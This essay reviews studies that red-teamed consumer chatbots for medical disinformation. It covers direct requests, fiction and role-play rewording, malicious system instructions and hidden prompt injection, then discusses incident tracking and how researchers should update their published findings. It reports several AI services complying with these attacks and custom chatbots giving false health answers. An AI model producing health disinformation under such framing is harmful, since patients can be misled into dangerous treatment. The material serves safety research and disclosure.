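The study does not show whether the reports had any effect, or whether OpenAI quietly acted on one, because Menz and colleagues had no comparison group of similar flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI may have changed ChatGPT for unrelated reasons. Google had replaced the model behind Bard, so the December test did not show whether anyone had tried to repair the old one. Copilot's safeguard weakened over the same period, and the team could not tell whether Microsoft had intended the change.

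The silence is also hard to interpret. Someone may have read a report and acted on it without replying, or the reports may not have reached the engineers responsible, since the team used whatever contact routes it found on the companies' websites.

The second round was also small. A tool that complied with a quarter of such requests would still refuse all ten about 6% of the time, so Claude's ten further refusals are weaker evidence than its 120 in September.

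A better study would measure several unrelated flaws, report a randomly chosen half of them, and measure all of them again a few weeks later. If the reported flaws shrank more than the unreported ones, reporting probably helped. Withholding serious flaws from developers would be hard to justify, but the team could use minor ones and keep the delay short. A developer might still respond to one report with a general repair that also reduces the unreported flaws, which would hide part of the effect.

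### The group's later tests

Modi, Menz and colleagues studied a different route, which requires control over a chatbot's standing instructions, in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025). They instructed five models to answer health questions falsely in a convincing scientific tone, then asked each one ten questions twice. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave disinformation every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20 answers, for a total of 88 out of 100. The earlier test did not give the attacker control over those instructions, so the results don't show that Claude had become less safe since 2023.

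In November 2025, the group returned to the original kind of request. For *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) sent 90 prompts on six topics to each of six services, starting a new session for each prompt. Thirty prompts were direct requests and 60 used fiction or role-play. The table shows how many prompts produced disinformation, alongside the 2023 results. The December 2023 column covers only the two cancer topics.

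| Service | September 2023, direct | December 2023 | November 2025, direct | November 2025, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40 of 40 | Complied only after rewording | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Bard, later Gemini | 37 of 40 | Complied directly | 0 of 30 | 58 of 60 |
| Copilot | 0 of 40 | Complied directly | 14 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| Llama through HuggingChat, later Meta AI | 36 of 40 | Complied directly | 14 of 30 | 52 of 60 |
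| Claude | 0 of 40 | Refused | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Grok | Not tested | Not tested | 19 of 30 | 35 of 60 |

Gemini's safeguard looks narrow. A team that repeated only the direct requests would have concluded that Google had solved the problem, but by November 2025, Gemini 3.0 Pro complied with all 30 role-play prompts. On two of the topics those prompts covered, the product had become easier to misuse. In December 2023, Gemini Pro refused even reworded requests to claim that vaccines cause autism or that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19.

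The narrowness seems more likely to come from general training against blunt requests for false information than from Google training its model on the prompts Menz and colleagues published. Their supplement also included reworded prompts, so training on the whole set should have stopped more of those.

ChatGPT probably did improve, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the scoring changed. In September 2023, 37 of its 40 articles carried a disclaimer that the content was fictional or that readers should check it with a doctor, and the team counted them all as disinformation. In 2025, the team did not count answers with a clear disclaimer that the content was inaccurate, so some of the 2023 articles might not have been counted under the 2025 rule.

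Modi and colleagues also say that Copilot declined between 2023 and 2025, but they compare the new result only with September 2023. Their group had already seen its safeguard fail in December 2023, so most of the decline may have happened in the first 12 weeks. A separate test suggests that Copilot remained vulnerable. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* reports that a model the researchers used through Copilot produced disinformation in 35 of 50 cases over four rounds of attempts, while two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek produced nearly all the disinformation requested.

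As of November 2025, ChatGPT and Claude resisted every prompt, while the other four of the six services failed often. Given no failures in 90 attempts, the true failure rate for either service on prompts like these is probably below about 3%. The group asked no legitimate questions, so its results do not show whether either service had also become less willing to help with legitimate work, such as a doctor's leaflet about cancer myths.

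### Whether anyone copied a published attack

Researchers often predict misuse. Ashley Hopkins, senior author on the 2025 *Annals* study, told reporters that malicious actors would inevitably try to exploit a vulnerable technology (Cyprus Mail, 2025). That is a reasonable expectation, but evidence of copying would need to show that an attack came after publication and shared some distinctive feature with the published method, such as unusual wording.

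The most suggestive evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT Store, where people share customised versions of ChatGPT. The *Annals* team built a disinformation chatbot there as a test and later deleted it. The Daily Star's *Can AI chatbots easily be misused to spread credible health misinformation?* reports that the team also found two public chatbots that behaved similarly. RT Magazine reported that the public chatbots gave disinformation 97% of the time.

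Ordinary errors probably do not explain such a high rate. The Brief (2026) summarises an audit by Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood of 1,500 custom medical chatbots and ten open models, in which a quarter to a third confidently stated incorrect medical facts. The two chatbots in the store were therefore probably following instructions to give false answers. But the team found these chatbots before publishing its paper, so their makers could not have copied the idea from it. The makers might have read earlier work, thought of the idea themselves or sincerely believed the false claims. The available accounts do not cover how many people used the chatbots or whether anyone came to harm.

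Commercial promotion can look like deliberate misuse of a flaw. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. Someone could plant false guidance by the same route, but a clinic can influence a chatbot just by advertising on its own website. The result does not show that any clinic tried to manipulate a model or had read research on how to do it.

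*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that people have also used AI to create fake health influencers on social media. These reports confirm that some people want to mass-produce misleading health content, the misuse Menz and colleagues warned about, but they do not connect any of those people to a published attack.

None of these cases documents someone copying a published attack on medical AI. Developers could look for better evidence by searching their own logs. A research team could put an unusual but harmless phrase in each prompt it publishes, then ask the developer how often that phrase appears over the next year. A careful attacker would remove the phrase, and some matches would come from other researchers, but a sudden rise would at least show that people were using the material. The count would also help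 estimate how much publication increases attacks, which is the least certain number in the earlier calculation of when publishing reduces harm.

### What incident databases can show

A team can search incident databases for the product, the kind of manipulation and any distinctive wording from the team's paper. It needs to read each entry, because an entry's label may be misleading. The OECD's monitor, which collects news articles about AI incidents and hazards, has an entry on the Utah prescription pilot, *AI Prescription Refill Program Sparks Safety Concerns in Utah*. The entry classes the pilot as an "AI incident" and lists the type of harm as physical injury, but its description mentions only concerns about what might happen. An AI system wrote the description and the explanation for the label, and the OECD warns that the monitor does not represent its official views.

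Anyone who counted such entries as injuries would overestimate the harm. The same database can also miss a great deal, because it depends on journalists hearing about a case. If each case of misuse independently has a probability d of reaching a database, the chance that n cases leave no entry is

P(no entry) = (1 − d)ⁿ

If d were 1% (an invented figure), 50 cases would leave no entry about 61% of the time, so finding nothing would be weak evidence that nothing had happened. With about 300 cases, the probability of finding nothing would fall to about 5%.

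Finding no reports of misuse is more reassuring when the misuse would be easy to notice. An attack that shut down a hospital's image-reading system would probably make the news, so finding no report of one is fairly reassuring. But a chatbot could recommend the wrong drug to scattered patients for months without a single report.

### Why harm from chatbot advice stays hidden

DeVerna and colleagues explain why such cases rarely surface. A doctor's advice goes into a chart and a harmful drug can lead to an adverse-event report, but a conversation with a chatbot usually produces neither record. Their analysis contains no new data and relies on comparing chatbots with other sources of medical advice. It has appeared in *Nature Health*, according to Digital Trends' *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem*.

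A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide and was later hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned that he had used ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was well enough to explain. They could not retrieve the conversation, so they never knew exactly what the chatbot had told him.

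According to the analysis, this kind of harm is hard to trace because outsiders cannot see the conversation and a fluent wrong answer gives the patient no reason to complain. If a chatbot wrongly reassures a patient about a symptom, the patient may never connect that answer with a late diagnosis.

Patients can often open their own chat history, save it and show it to a doctor, so DeVerna and colleagues somewhat overstate the problem when they write that no record exists outside the platform. Surveys can also detect some harm. In one reported by CTV News, people who followed health advice from AI were five times more likely to say they had experienced an adverse reaction or other negative effect. This shows that some patients link harm to the advice, though it does not prove that the advice caused the harm, since sicker people may be more likely to seek and follow it.

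The researchers propose giving users a right to their own health conversations and creating a harm-reporting system like the one for drugs. They also want independent researchers to have continuing access to deployed systems, because a company that reports on itself can decide what counts as harm. These measures would help with ordinary errors, but investigating deliberate manipulation requires a fuller record, because the patient's chat may not show what caused the error. In the prompt-injection test by Lee and colleagues, for example, software added hidden text after the patient sent the message. An investigator would need everything the model received, including its standing instructions and any documents it retrieved.

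Until such a system exists, a clinician who sees an unexplained poisoning or a strange change in medication can ask whether the patient consulted a chatbot and request a copy of the conversation. If a hidden instruction might be involved, the clinician can report the case to the developer before the logs disappear.

### Updating the publication

When a repair works, the team should add a dated note to the paper giving the product version, the interface and the result of the re-test. It should keep the original figures, because they remain true of the old version, which some hospitals may still run. The team should also write to everyone it warned privately, because a hospital that switched off a feature needs to know whether to switch it back on and may not check the paper.

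The note should describe a partial repair as partial. For the invented chatbot above, it might read: "The update reduced dangerous answers to the published prompts from 60% to 15%. We found no clear improvement on new prompts, and refusals of ordinary questions rose from 2% to 9%." Saying that the developer had fixed the flaw would encourage hospitals to drop other precautions too early.

If the flaw affects more products than reported, the team should tell the developers of those products before naming them publicly. A long second embargo makes little sense once the method is public, since attackers can try it on other products, but even a week gives a developer time to add a filter. The team should then update the list of affected systems with the date it tested each one. If the flaw affects fewer products than reported, or the team finds an error in its scoring, it should publish a correction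 as prominent as the original report.

An update helps only if later readers see it. A preprint server can carry a new version, while a journal article needs a formal correction or a linked follow-up. The team should also update the description of any dataset, because people may download the data without reading the paper. Later papers can muddle even a prominent result. Menz and colleagues reported Copilot's reversal in their abstract, and *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the field, repeats it correctly. The same group's 2026 paper is less consistent. Its introduction lists Copilot among the tools that often produced disinformation in the 2023 study, but its comparison over time describes Copilot as having refused every direct request that year.
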